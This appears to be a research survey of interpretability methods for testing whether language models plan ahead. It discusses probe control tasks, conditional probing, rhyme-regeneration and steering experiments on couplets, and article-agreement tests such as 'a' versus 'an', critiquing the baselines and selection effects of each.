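Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by itself. In their example, a probe reads each word's hidden state and predicts the word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. English grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only memorise which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

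They compared two probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the larger one could learn meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Probe size also matters in the planning studies. Dong and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer of up to 1,024 units, although accuracy levelled off at 128 units or fewer, while Ma and Rui used linear probes.

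For couplets, a control task could pair the ending of each first line with a random word. "Fright" would always go with "garden", for example, and "grab it" with "window". If a probe learns these pairs as easily as the real rhymes, its success in predicting "rabbit" could be due to memorisation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels make them unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has only one label in the control task, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity ranked one kind of probe as the worst of those tested, but another test in the same paper gave the opposite result. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a model's representations cannot contain information about random labels. In fact, they contain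 the word's identity, which determines its label.

A more recent design avoids some of this by shuffling labels within groups. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether pasting in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control task therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the true labels than the shuffled ones.

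The same method would work for rhymes. Researchers could shuffle the target words among poms of one rhyme family, so that a poem ending in "night" might be labeled "light". A probe that detects only the sound "-ight" would do equally well on the true and shuffled labels. If a probe does better on the true labels, it uses information that distinguishes "night" from "light".

High selectivity rules out a probe that only memorises its labels, but the probe could still be detecting the poem's topic. A poem about owls makes "night" likely in any case, so a hidden state that represents owls will help the probe predict "night" even if the model has not planned that word.

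### What the text alone gives away

To control for words that the prompt already makes likely, a researcher can train a second predictor on the prompt text alone and test it on the same examples as the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison on a different topic. Its probe could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, but simple features of the text reached 94 to 95% because the question usually mentioned the year. The paper also found that hidden states added about 3 percentage points or less when predicting whether an answer would be correct, and 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up.

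*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, and tests them on 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. On these requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B score 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a classifier that uses only which words occur. A similar test for poetry might use first lines whose subject suggests one rhyme when the model goes on to write another.

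Subtracting the score of the text-only predictor from that of the probe can mislead, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of them predicts the last word correctly in 50 poems out of 100. The difference is zero, and the hidden state seems to add nothing. But if they succeed on different poems, a predictor with access to both might get 70 right. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure this directly. Where *B* is the baseline information and *h* is the hidden state, they train one probe on both together and another on *B* alone, with zeros in place of *h*:

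gain = score(*B*, *h*) − score(*B*, 0)

In the invented example, the gain is 20 points. For ELMo, simple subtraction suggested that the second layer held clearly less information about parts of speech than the first (0.16 bits against 0.20), but after conditioning on the identity of the word, the two layers were nearly level, at 0.20 and 0.22. For a couplet, *B* might contain the first line's main nouns and the word to rhyme with, and the gain would be whatever the line break adds beyond those.

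However strong the baseline, there is a limit to what a probe at the line break can show. The model computes the hidden state there from the first line and nothing else. If the software then draws the second line at random, the last word depends on the first line *x* and on chance. For any probe, therefore,

average of log P_probe(*w* | *h*) ≤ average of log P(*w* | *x*)

The right-hand side uses the full-context baseline. A perfect probe could only match this baseline, even in a model that plans every rhyme. If the model always outputs the most likely token, the first line determines the last word, so a good enough text-only predictor would always be right.

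Probes can measure how easy the information is to use. Hewitt and colleagues compare a document with an encrypted copy. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but a simple classifier can use only the unencrypted one. Similarly, a probe that beats an equally simple predictor on the text shows that the model has already done some work towards the last word. The size of the probe's advantage depends on the predictor it is compared with. If the predictor sees only a list of the words in the prompt, the probe would have a large advantage even if the model had only worked out how "grab it" sounds. A second language model as capable as the first might predict the rhyme so well from the text that the probe had no advantage, even if the first model did plan.

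### Which comparisons the planning studies made

| Study | What the probe predicted | Baseline | Test of whether the model uses the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pal and colleagues | The next few tokens of ordinary text | Bigram model, at one distance only | Pasted the state into another prompt |
| Dong and colleagues | Six properties of a response | Random guessing | None |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The animal in a story | None of their own | Swapped the last token's states |
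| Ma and Rui | The last word of a couplet | Word frequency on ordinary text; other positions in the poem | Patching |

None of the four used a control task with random labels, conditional probing, or a predictor trained on the text of the same prompts. The bigram model in *Future Lens* comes closest to such a predictor, since it uses some of the text. All three comparisons take little compute once the hidden states are saved. A text-only predictor for Ma and Rui's couplets would need only the first lines and the words that the models rhymed with them.

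### Doing without a probe

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, take the probe out of the procedure, on the grounds that it may add knowledge of its own. They train a network to compress a group of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes. Then they count how often each code for the states before an answer occurs together with each code for the states of later tokens, and compute the mutual information:

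I(*A*; *B*) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [ p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*)) ]

This measure is zero if the two codes are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. Because the codes discard a lot of detail, the researchers interpret only differences between values within the same experiment.

They applied the method to small models, built like the smallest version of GPT-3, and looked for two properties of a good planner. A forward-looking model computes information relevant to tokens beyond the next one. A branch-aware model keeps track of valid alternatives to the answer it gives. On a task of finding a route through a network of points, the hidden states before the answer contained information about tokens well beyond the next. On an artificial grammar, where most of the rules are local, the information was concentrated near the next token. The models also retained information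 about correct routes that they did not take. Training them to predict several tokens at once made them only modestly more forward-looking.

The first version of the paper, *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, listed statefulness as a third property of planning, meaning that a model builds on its earlier computations when it makes later predictions. The models drew most on their last layers and the most recent tokens, although earlier states remained informative. The current version keeps this analysis but no longer counts statefulness as a property of planning.

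Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and the likelihood of the answer is one reason not to. In the route-finding task, the prompt lists all the connections and so determines which routes are valid. Hidden states before and after the start of the answer would share information even if they only reflected this list. Conditioning on the whole prompt, as one might with a word's frequency or topic, would not help. The prompt completely determines the earlier hidden states, so the remaining mutual information would be zero for every model, including one that plans.

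## Hiding part of the text and regenerating the last word

Probes test whether the hidden states at the line break represent the target word. Backward planning should show in the text itself, so anyone can test for it without access to hidden states. But checking that the last word fits the words before it can't distinguish planning from improvising, because "rabbit" suits "like a starving" in either case.

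What separates the two accounts is whether the middle words already made the rhyme likely before the model had to produce it. To find out, a researcher can delete the first line, cut off the last word of the second line and have the model complete what remains. The model can no longer look back at "grab it". If it still returns to a word that rhymes with it more often than chance would explain, something in the middle words must be leading there. In symbols, this regeneration test estimates

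average of P(*R* | *m*), over the middle words *m* that the model wrote after the first line *x*

where *R* is the rhyme family. The first line influences which middle words enter the average, but it is absent from the probability itself. If the test used P(*R* | *x*, *m*) instead, the model could see the first line and rhyme with it after almost any middle words.

### "Enduring every trick"

Maar and colleagues introduced the test with a couplet about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B continued it with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In the test, the model would get only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the first line or the heading that announced a rhyming couplet.

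Houses endure storms more often than tricks, so a model that sees only those words probably won't write "trick". Gemma's other attempts at the couplet included "a steadfast trick" and "a testament to stick", whose last words are no easier to guess. The model seems to have improvised these lines, choosing a rhyme for "brick" only when it reached the end. When the researchers steered it towards rhymes in "-ain", it preferred "enduring sun and rain", where "sun and" leads to "rain" even if "brick" doesn't appear in the text. Steering raised the odds of "sun" over "every" from about 1:13 to about 240:1, so it affected the line well before the rhyme.

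One couplet is weak evidence, and neither "-ick" nor "-ain" is among the ten rhyme families in the main experiment. For each of those ten, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines. Maar and colleagues used 85 of them to prepare the steering and kept 20 for testing. They tested 23 open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, or 1,000 couplets per rhyme family. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of each couplet, had the same model supply a new last word, and counted how often that word belonged to the original rhyme family.

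They also needed a chance level, because a model will sometimes write a word like "night" whatever the line is about. They took the lines that a model had written for one family, say "-ight", and measured how often the regenerated word fell into each of the other nine. The average of those nine rates is the chance level.

The regeneration rate was above chance in all 23 models, including the smallest. The paper plots the rates but doesn't give the percentages in the text, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be, because every model completed the same 200 test lines, and anything about those lines that made the rhymes easy to recover would have helped all of them. For the same reason, the 1,000 couplets per family provide much less information than 1,000 independent ones, and an error estimate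 should treat the 20 first lines as the sample.

In the steered version, the researchers gave the model a first line from one family and pushed its hidden state towards another, for example from "-ee" to "-ight". They tested 20 pairs of families, again with 1,000 couplets per pair. With the first line hidden, the steered lines led to a last word from the new family about as often as ordinary lines led to one from their own. This is more informative than the unsteered result, since it shows that changing one hidden state at the end of the first line affects which family the following words lead to. Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position where steering worked best, which inflates the steered rate a little. Choosing them on one set of first lines and measuring on another would remove that advantage.

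### Swapping the middle words in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning with the first line visible and got mostly negative results. They had Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics. Five smaller Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then wrote a second line for every first line, choosing the most likely token at each step.

For the couplets that rhymed, the researchers looked for features at the end of the first line that represent its sound, and multiplied their activations by −3. They then added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different sound, at seven times their original strength. Each model wrote a new second line under this steering. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that even the 14B model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering.

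Each first line now had two second lines, the original and the one the model wrote under steering. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both and had the model complete each one, after the same first line, with the steering on. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the steered line to prepare for the new rhyme, they should have led to it more often than the original words did. But the new rhyme was about equally likely after either.

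Steering did change the middle words, though. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a line sampled at random without steering. In the two smallest models, it diverged no sooner. So in the larger models the rhyme features do influence the words before the rhyme, but the new words hardly lead up to the new rhyme any better. Any change to a hidden state may change the words that follow, which is weak evidence of planning unless those words suit the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen do find a trend in that direction at 8B and 14B, where the steered words favour the new rhyme slightly more and the old one slightly less.

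They ran the same comparison with the steering off, this time counting how often the model produced the original rhyme. It did so nearly 100% of the time after the original middle words and about 60% of the time after the steered ones. The 40-point gap looks like good evidence that the original words suited the original rhyme.

Most of the difference could be an effect of selection, as Hanna and Ameisen point out. They kept a couplet only if its second line rhymed, then gave the model the same text again. A model that always takes the most likely token will write the same last word, so a figure near 100% is almost guaranteed. The steered middle words had not been selected this way. A model that plans nothing and finds a rhyme for 60% of its lines would score 100% if we kept only its successes and repeated them, but 60% if we gave it fresh middle words.

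The remedy is to treat both sides of the comparison the same way. For each couplet, the model could write another unsteered second line, sampled at random so that it differs from the first. The researcher would keep this line whether or not it rhymed, cut off its last word, and measure how often the model regenerates the original rhyme. If that also happens about 60% of the time, the steered middle words make the original rhyme no less likely than other middle words do, and the gap is not evidence of planning.

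### Why one test can succeed where the other fails

Qwen-3 8B and 14B took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The tests measure different things.

When the first line is hidden, only the middle words can make the rhyme more likely, so even a small effect from them may show. When the first line is visible, the model can use it to rhyme without any help from the middle words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bathed in a golden" leads to a word in "-ight" 30% of the time with no first line, and "where true joy will" does so 1% of the time. The regeneration test would show a difference of 29 points. With a first line ending in "height" visible, the model might rhyme 60% of the time after "bathed in a golden" and 55% after "where true joy will", because it can find a rhyming word to end either line, and a 5-point difference is easy to miss.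 The steering in the Qwen-3 test has a similar effect, since it keeps pushing the model towards the new rhyme while the researcher measures what the middle words contribute.

The comparisons differ as well. In the unsteered version of their test, Maar and colleagues compared the rhyme family that the first line called for with other families, which may differ in how common their words are and how well they suit the poem's subject. Hanna and Ameisen compared two continuations of the same first line, which keeps the subject much more consistent. The regeneration test is therefore more likely to detect real backward planning, but also more likely to give a false positive.

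It would be easy to combine them. A researcher could take the original and steered middle words from the Qwen-3 experiment, hide the first line, switch off the steering, and calculate

P(new rhyme | steered middle words) − P(new rhyme | original middle words)

A clearly positive difference would mean that steering had produced words that lead to the new rhyme on their own. The results of Maar and colleagues already come close to showing this. Their steered lines led to the new rhyme family more often than chance, defined as how often unsteered lines lead to families they were not written for.

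### The subject of the poem survives the deletion

Deleting the first line removes its sound, but the second line is usually about the same subject. For example, the unsteered model continued a couplet about a bird's wing with "where true joy will sing", and "sing" fits the subject of birds whether or not it rhymes. A model that only stayed on the subject would often write lines that lead to "sing" or "wing", so it would score above chance for "-ing" without having planned a rhyme.

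The Qwen-3 couplets have the same problem. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit". After a line about dread that ends in "breath", it wrote one that ends in "death". In both cases the rhyme word fits the subject as well as the sound. This is probably common, because the writer of the first line also chose its last word to suit the subject. For example, lines that end in "-ight" tend to be about nights and lights, and lines that end in "-oat" tend to be about boats.

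Steering helps because it changes the rhyme while keeping the first line the same. But the steering vector is a difference between averages over many lines, and if most of the "-ight" lines are about darkness and stars, the vector will encode some of that subject matter as well as the sound. We would expect "Bathed in a golden light" whether the vector pushed the model towards the "-ight" sound or towards the subject of light.

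An experiment on Gemma 3 27B gives better evidence against the topic explanation. Maar and colleagues stopped later words from attending to certain positions. When they blocked both the last word of the first line and the line break after it, the model could no longer do the task well, even though later words could still attend to the rest of the line, which carries most of the topic. The model still did well when they blocked only one of the two positions, although regeneration was best with neither blocked. If the topic alone explained the regeneration rate, blocking the end of the line should have mattered less. But the experiment covers only one model, and the blocked word is often the best clue to the topic, as "wing" is.

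The cleanest fix is to use pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word. For example, "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" could become "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's flight". The model writes a second line for each. The researcher then hides the first lines, has the model regenerate the last word of each second line, and counts how many end in "-ing" and "-ight". Both versions mention a bird, so the bird can't explain a difference between them. Jacopin built pairs like this for an activation patching experiment, and they could be used here too. It would also help to check which words the model produces. If the "-ight" lines yield only "night" and "light", the subject of the poem could still explain the result, whereas a wider range that includes "polite" and "kite" would suggest that the sound explains it.

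### Common rhymes and near rhymes

Words like "night", "light" and "right" are far more common in English than words like "coat", "boat" and "goat". Suppose that the model doesn't plan ahead, and that whatever the line, the regenerated word ends in "-ight" 6% of the time and "-oat" 1% of the time. With just these two families, lines written for "-ight" would produce a matching word 6% of the time against a chance level of 1%, which would look like planning. Lines written for "-oat" would produce a matching word 1% of the time against a chance level of 6%, which would look like the reverse.

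Averaged over both families, the rate and the chance level are each 3.5%, so the illusion disappears. The same is true with ten families if each counts equally, as in Maar and colleagues' design. Family frequency is therefore a poor explanation for their overall result. It remains a problem for any single family, though, and they plot the families separately for Gemma 3 27B. For "-ight", the right comparison is between how often "-ight" words complete lines written for "-ight" and how often they complete lines written for the other nine families. Making this comparison for each family removes the effect of its frequency.

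Each pair of rhyme families should have its own chance level, because some families sound alike. In one of Jacopin's experiments, on Gemma 2 2B, the prompts called for a rhyme with "about", and steering targeted the family of "around". Even without steering, 21 of 720 lines ended in the target family. The two families share a vowel, and language models often produce near rhymes. Among the ten families in the larger study, "-ip", "-it" and "-ing" also share a vowel, and steering from "-ing" to "-ip" was one of the 20 pairs. An average over nine families will set the chance level for that pair too low. Researchers can measure the pair's own chance level by counting how often unsteered "-ing" lines lead to "-ip".

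### Stock phrases and repeated words

Hanna and Ameisen noticed that when Qwen-3 14B ended a line with "in the night", a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote that word. They suspect local planning, in which the model prepares a short phrase but not the whole line. To test this, they activated such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. This could turn a sentence about a girl who saw a cat into one where she saw a cat "in the night". Even with the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and had changed the words before it to fit.

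A phrase like this would raise the regeneration rate in two ways that involve little or no planning of the line. The model may select "night" two words before the end, which is only a very modest form of planning. Or it may write "in the" because that phrase is common near the end of a line in poems, and "night" is then an easy way to finish. Some evidence suggests that preparation starts late when it occurs. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry information about the rhyme to the second line, and these contributed significantly at only a few positions, usually towards the end.

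To measure this, a researcher could remove the last word, then the last two, three and four, let the model finish the line each time, and plot how often the original rhyme family comes back. If the model wrote the whole line to end in "-ight", the first few words should still slightly favour that family. If the effect comes from the phrase "in the night", it will disappear once "in the" is removed.

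Repetition can also give away the answer. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features that mark the approach of a line's end, some models produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Anyone who sees "gray lay" can guess the sound of the next word without knowing the first line. In Jacopin's "around" experiment, steering at the line break seemed to raise the number of lines in the target family from 21 to 38 out of 720. But it usually did so by making "around" the first word of the line, and some lines then ended with "around" as well. Without the lines that ended with "around", the rise was only from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance. None of the steered lines that lacked "around" ended in its family. A regeneration test should therefore report its result both with and without the lines whose middle words include a member of the target family.

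### Keeping only the lines that rhyme

Testing for planning only in couplets that rhyme can make a model appear to plan backward when it doesn't. The restriction seems reasonable because a failed rhyme can hardly show a successful plan.

A hypothetical model improvises its second line after a first line ending in "-ight". Just before the last word, half of its second lines happen to read "in the middle of the" and half read "he sat upon the". The model rhymes 90% of the "middle of the" lines, usually with "night", and 20% of the "sat upon the" lines. When the first line is hidden and the model regenerates the last word, it produces a word in "-ight" 60% of the time after "in the middle of the" and never after "he sat upon the", so the overall regeneration rate is 30%. Lines that it writes for other rhyme families have the same mixture of endings and also produce "-ight" 30% of the time, so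 the test correctly finds no evidence of planning.

If the researcher keeps only the couplets that rhyme, 45 lines of the "middle of the" kind and 10 of the other kind remain out of 100. The favourable phrase now makes up 82% of the sample instead of 50%, and the regeneration rate rises to 49%. This increase comes from the researcher's selection, since the rhyme had no effect on which middle words the model produced.

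Maar and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the couplets, including those that failed to rhyme, so their regeneration rate mixes the ability to plan with the ability to rhyme. They found that all their measures rise with rhyming ability, and a model that rhymes poorly will write few lines that lead to the right sound, whatever it represents internally. A researcher who wants to set the failures aside can use one batch of couplets to pick first lines for which the model usually finds a rhyme, then run the test on a new batch written from those first lines, with every line included. This limits the sample to easy first lines without favouring middle words that happened to lead to a rhyme.

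### When a model reads its own writing

In a regeneration test, the model continues its own words, but somebody else wrote the first line. This may matter, because a model seems to predict its own text differently from other people's. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Each list began from a different number, and the models always took the most likely token. The researchers then tried to predict each guess from the hidden state about three guesses earlier, which worked poorly near the start of the lists. As the models' own numbers accumulated, the hidden state explained more of the variation, reaching nearly 80% for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

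Yan and colleagues interpret the rise as a plan becoming firmer. In their view, a human-written prompt is slightly foreign to the model, so its plan starts out vague and becomes more definite as the model's own words fill the context. The rise could also come from repetition. A model that always takes the most likely token can fall into a repeating pattern, which makes its later numbers as predictable as those of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6. A predictor that uses only the text would help to decide between these explanations. Testing on lists kept out of the fitting would also help, since each regression had 69 lists to learn from and several thousand values per hidden state.

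Their other experiment is less open to this objection because it measures the first number a model writes. The models received 64 numbers from a bell curve and continued the list with 64 more. They then received only their own 64 numbers and continued again. For a true average of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own numbers. For a true average of 50, the figures were 43.7 and 49.2. But for a true average of −30, Llama did slightly worse after its own numbers, and none of Qwen's seven differences was statistically significant.

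Yan and colleagues worked only with numbers, and leave open whether free text behaves the same way. If it does, a model may pick up hints in its own middle words that another reader would miss, so it would be worth having a second model complete the same lines. If the second model also returns to the rhyme, the middle words lead there in ordinary English, and not only through the first model's habits. The line break after someone else's first line, where most of these studies look for a firm plan, would also be a poor place to find one. Letting each model write its own first lines would test this and need not cost much, since the computing for the whole 23-model study came to between $600 and $800, according to the project's page on Manifund, a website for funding research.

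## Grammatical contrast pairs such as "a" and "an"

Many word choices can lead to the same rhyme, so it is hard to judge whether a model chose the words in a line of verse to prepare for its ending. English articles are a simpler case because only one word comes between the prompt and the noun, and each noun has one correct article. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the noun is "accountant" and with "a" if it is "bookkeeper". The two articles mean the same thing, and the choice depends only on the sound of a noun that the model has not written yet.

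The "an" here is hard to predict without some idea of what comes next, unlike the "is" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a representation of "accountant" causes a model to write both "an" and "accountant", it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, although the plan covers only two words.

Tests that use articles need a baseline too, because "a" is far more common than "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right most of the time without anticipating the word that follows.

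### Brain responses to an unexpected article

Psychologists used articles this way long before language model researchers did. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005), in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, tested whether people predict words as they read. They measured the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller for predictable words. A small N400 to a noun could mean that the reader had predicted it, or that the noun was easy to fit into the sentence once it appeared, much as "rabbit" fits after "like a starving" whether or not a model planned it.

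They therefore looked at the article before the noun. One of their sentences began "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly" and continued with either "a kite" or "an airplane". Both continuations make sense, and "an" is no harder to understand than "a". If readers respond differently to "an", they probably already expected a word that takes "a", such as "kite".

The test requires a measure of how predictable each word is, so other people completed the unfinished sentences before the experiment. A word's cloze probability is the percentage of them who supplied it. In the example, 86% continued with "a", and 89% of those who saw the sentence up to "a" continued with "kite". In the experiment, 32 readers saw the sentences one word at a time. Less predictable articles produced larger N400s, with a correlation of magnitude 0.68 at the top of the head. For nouns, the magnitude was 0.79.

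Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 readers and new norms. Going from 0% to 100% cloze probability changed the response by 2.22 microvolts for nouns (95% confidence interval 1.76 to 2.69) and by 0.29 microvolts for articles, with an interval that included zero (−0.08 to 0.67). They estimated that the article effect in the original experiment was about 1.25 microvolts.

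Nieuwland and colleagues also found weaknesses in the original analysis, which had reduced 2,560 responses to ten averages, one for each tenth of the cloze scale. These averages counted equally, although the lowest tenth contained 37.5% of the data and the highest about 4%. The confidence interval for the correlation of 0.68 ran from 0.09 to 0.92. The readers in the replication knew the rule for "a" and "an", since a wrong article, as in "a apple", produced a strong response at the noun. Nieuwland and colleagues conclude that readers may respond to an unexpected article, but that the effect is probably far smaller than first reported.

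Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017), in *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, then argued that the response to an article should follow its surprisal, −log P(article), rather than its raw probability. If the noun directly follows the article, a reader who sees "an" can rule out "kite" and should divide the probability of every remaining noun by P("an"). The size of this update, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, is exactly −log P("an"). With surprisal as the predictor, the replication data did show an effect at the article.

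Nieuwland and colleagues replied that taking logarithms also strengthened an apparent effect in the period before the article appeared, when no real effect was possible. Taking logarithms also gives great weight to articles that nobody supplied in the norming study, whose probability is hard to estimate. The question is still open. *Got it right up front?* (Haeuser and Borovsky, 2025) reports further evidence of graded prediction at the article, from a self-paced reading study.

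The articles may also have been a weak test, because someone who expects "kite" and reads "an" can still expect "an old kite". In two large collections of English text, a noun came directly after "a" or "an" only 33% of the time. A language model that plans to write "accountant" can likewise write "a certified accountant", and a test that accepts only "an" will count this as a failure to plan.

### Three agreement tasks for Qwen-3

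Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of sentences in which a short grammatical word has to agree with a later one. They gave the sentences to six Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

| Task | Example | Expected continuation | Items | Share of the commoner form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458 | 77% "a" |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 | about 78% "are" |
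| el/la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo ("the octopus") | 411 | 54% "el" |

In the a/an set, 353 of the 458 nouns take "a", so a model that always answers "a" scores 77%. The figure for is/are is an estimate that assumes the 360 items evenly cover the 36 ways to subtract a smaller number from a larger one when both are between 1 and 9. Eight of those subtractions leave 1, so 80 items would call for "is".

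Overall accuracy can therefore hide complete failure on the rarer form. A model that chose correctly for 90% of the "a" nouns and a third of the "an" nouns would also score 77%, although it was clearly using some information about the noun. To distinguish such models, Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each form, which is the share of items needing that form for which the model predicts it. A model that always answers "a" has a recall of 100% for "a" and 0% for "an". Recall is needed for both forms because a model could reach 100% for "an" by always answering "an".

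All six models had recall above 80% for "a". For "an", the two smallest models scored zero because they always predicted "a". Recall rose with model size and passed 80% at 14B parameters. On is/are, every model did well when the correct answer was "are". When it was "is", the 0.6B and 1.7B models failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the models from 8B up were perfect.

The Spanish results were weaker. Recall for "la" rose with model size but never passed 60%, and no model had perfect recall even for "el". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not very good at languages other than English and Chinese. Spanish could provide a stricter test than English, because a Spanish article has to agree with its noun even when an adjective comes between them. A model therefore can't make up for a wrong article by adding an adjective, as it can in English.

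The models above were all trained to follow instructions. Versions without that training did slightly better on a/an but much worse on "is", even though they could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the a/an task resembles ordinary text and instruction training includes a lot of mathematics.

### The example in the prompt

Without an example, the models often continued the a/an sentences with something other than an article. Each prompt therefore began with a randomly chosen completed sentence from the same set, such as one ending in "is a therapist". However, a model might copy the article from the example.

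Since the examples came from the same set, about 77% of them would contain "a", whichever article the new sentence needed. A model that only copied the example's article would have a recall of about 77% for "a" and 23% for "an". Copying alone therefore can't explain the 14B model's result, which was above 80% for both. But it could have lowered the mid-sized models' scores on "an", because most sentences that needed "an" would have followed an example with "a". Running every sentence twice, once after an "a" example and once after an "an" example, would measure the effect.

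### Giving the model the wrong article

The smaller models might have failed because they could not identify what the sentence was describing. To check, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article or verb and looked at the next word each model predicted.

After the right article, models above 4B parameters produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and even the smallest did so fairly often. After the right verb, every model gave the right number. The small models also gave the right number after the wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could evidently do the subtraction, but the result did not affect their choice of verb. This is consistent with improvisation, in which a model works out the number only when it has to produce it.

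In the 14B and 32B models, by contrast, accuracy on the number fell sharply after the wrong verb. After "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the subtraction gave, changing the answer to fit the grammar. A model can therefore produce a matching verb and number either by planning the number and choosing a verb to suit it, or by guessing the verb and choosing a number to suit that. Because both produce agreement, agreement alone is no evidence of planning. A test for planning should instead check whether the verb is right for the number that the subtraction gives.

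After the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun 30 to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant". Hanna and Ameisen interpret this as a plan strong enough to override the article. They point out that the chance level is near zero, because a model could write any word. But the job description is still in the prompt and makes "accountant" likely, whether or not the model planned the word before the article. A fairer baseline would be how often a model without a plan would write "accountant" after the same description and the wrong article.

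### Turning the noun's features off and up

To find out whether the intended noun affects the article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features active at "is", just before the article. They selected a feature if it raised the probability of the noun (or its first part), or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. For "accountant", the selected features include one related to accounting and one that promotes words beginning with "acc".

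When a model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero, which made "an" less likely where it was correct. When it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely where it was correct. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The 4B and 8B models also responded, so they seem to have much of the mechanism even though they often fail. Far fewer noun features are active when these models fail on "an" than when they succeed.

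Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference between "a" and "an" to prior probability. A model writes "a" by default, so it needs information about the noun to write "an". With a feature for "doctor" removed, the model still writes "a", which is correct.

Part of the difference may come from measuring it in percentage points. Suppose that a model with no information about the noun writes "a" 90% of the time and "an" 10%, and that noun features add 4 to the log-odds of the right article. The probability of "a" then rises from 90% to 99.8% when "a" is right, and that of "an" rises from 10% to 86% when "an" is right. Setting the features to zero therefore lowers the probability of "a" by 10 points and that of "an" by 76, although the features are equally strong in both cases. This could explain why removing features hardly affected "a", but not why amplifying them did so little, because Hanna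 and Ameisen amplified them only where the model had got the article wrong, so the probability of the right article could still rise substantially. "A" seems to be closer to a default than to a choice based on the noun.

The results for is/are were similar, with effects only on "is". Features for the number 1 were also more common than features for larger numbers. In Spanish, changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because the models had few of them.

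### Random features and indirect effects

Changing any feature may disturb a model, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with the same number of random features, chosen from those active at the same position as the noun features. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, and amplifying them did not help. This rules out the possibility that amplifying just any feature will produce "an". The control is weak, though, because most random features have nothing to do with jobs or nouns. A better one would amplify the features of a different job. If "bookkeeper" features also raised the probability of "an", the effect would have little to do with the sound of the planned word.

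An experiment in Chinese comes close to this. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that called for ten different measure words. They then weakened a model's features for the noun in one sentence and added its features for the noun in another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the least responsive model and 52% in the most responsive. With ten possible answers, a general preference for one of them could not explain these changes. But the sample is small, and they chose the sentences because the larger models already handled them well.

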